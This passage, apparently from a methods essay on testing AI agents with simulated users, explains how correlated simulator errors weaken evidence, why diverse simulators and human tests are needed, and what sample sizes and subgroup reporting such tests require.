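Suppose training has brought no real improvement, but each of nine simulators has a 20% chance of wrongly showing one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all nine are wrong is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. If there is instead a 10% chance that a shared blind spot makes all nine wrong, and their other errors are independent, the chance that all nine are wrong is about 1 in 10, even if each simulator's total error rate is still 20%.

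More generally, if the errors of *n* simulators have the same variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent simulators. With nine simulators and a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8. However many simulators the developer adds, the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

These correlations are only illustrative, but many simulators do differ from people in similar ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that all 31 of their simulators shared broad differences from people, including too much cooperation and too little variety in style. The errors are not identical, since Kantharuban and Mueller's agent succeeded with 70% of GPT-5.4 Mini's simulated users and 40% of Gemini's when neither had a persona. Agreement among simulators is therefore some evidence that a result does not depend on one model, but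 weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent simulators would be.

### What a sound test needs

Test simulators should differ both in how they were built and in which company supplied the underlying model. A good set might combine a role-playing model, a rule-based simulator and a model trained on human messages, none closely related to the training simulator or the judge. Simulators with different names can still share a data source. For example, RealUserSim, CUE, *ODYSSIM* and the simulator from Suh and colleagues all draw on WildChat, so they could all miss the kinds of users who rarely appear in it.

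Any claim about how well agents work with people also needs a test with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. Researchers can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. Ideally, some participants would bring their own problems, because people in both τ-bench studies played assigned customer roles, and someone who has actually bought a faulty product may be more persistent or less patient.

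The test must also be large enough to detect the claimed improvement. The table gives the approximate number of independent conversations each agent needs for the test to detect a true difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Conversations per agent |
|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 |

A test needs more conversations in total if each person holds several instead of one. With four conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, it needs 30% more. Simulated conversations cannot make up for a shortage of human ones, because they measure success with simulated users rather than with people.

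Finally, researchers should report results for the worst-served group as well as the average. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the average for the United States was 45.2%, but the rate among older AAVE speakers was 33.4%. Researchers should choose the groups before the test, since the lowest of many small groups may be low by chance, and recruit enough people in each. Only 22 older AAVE speakers took part, with four tasks each, so the margin of error is at least 10 points either way. Detecting an improvement from 33% to 43% in that group alone would take about 370 conversations per agent.
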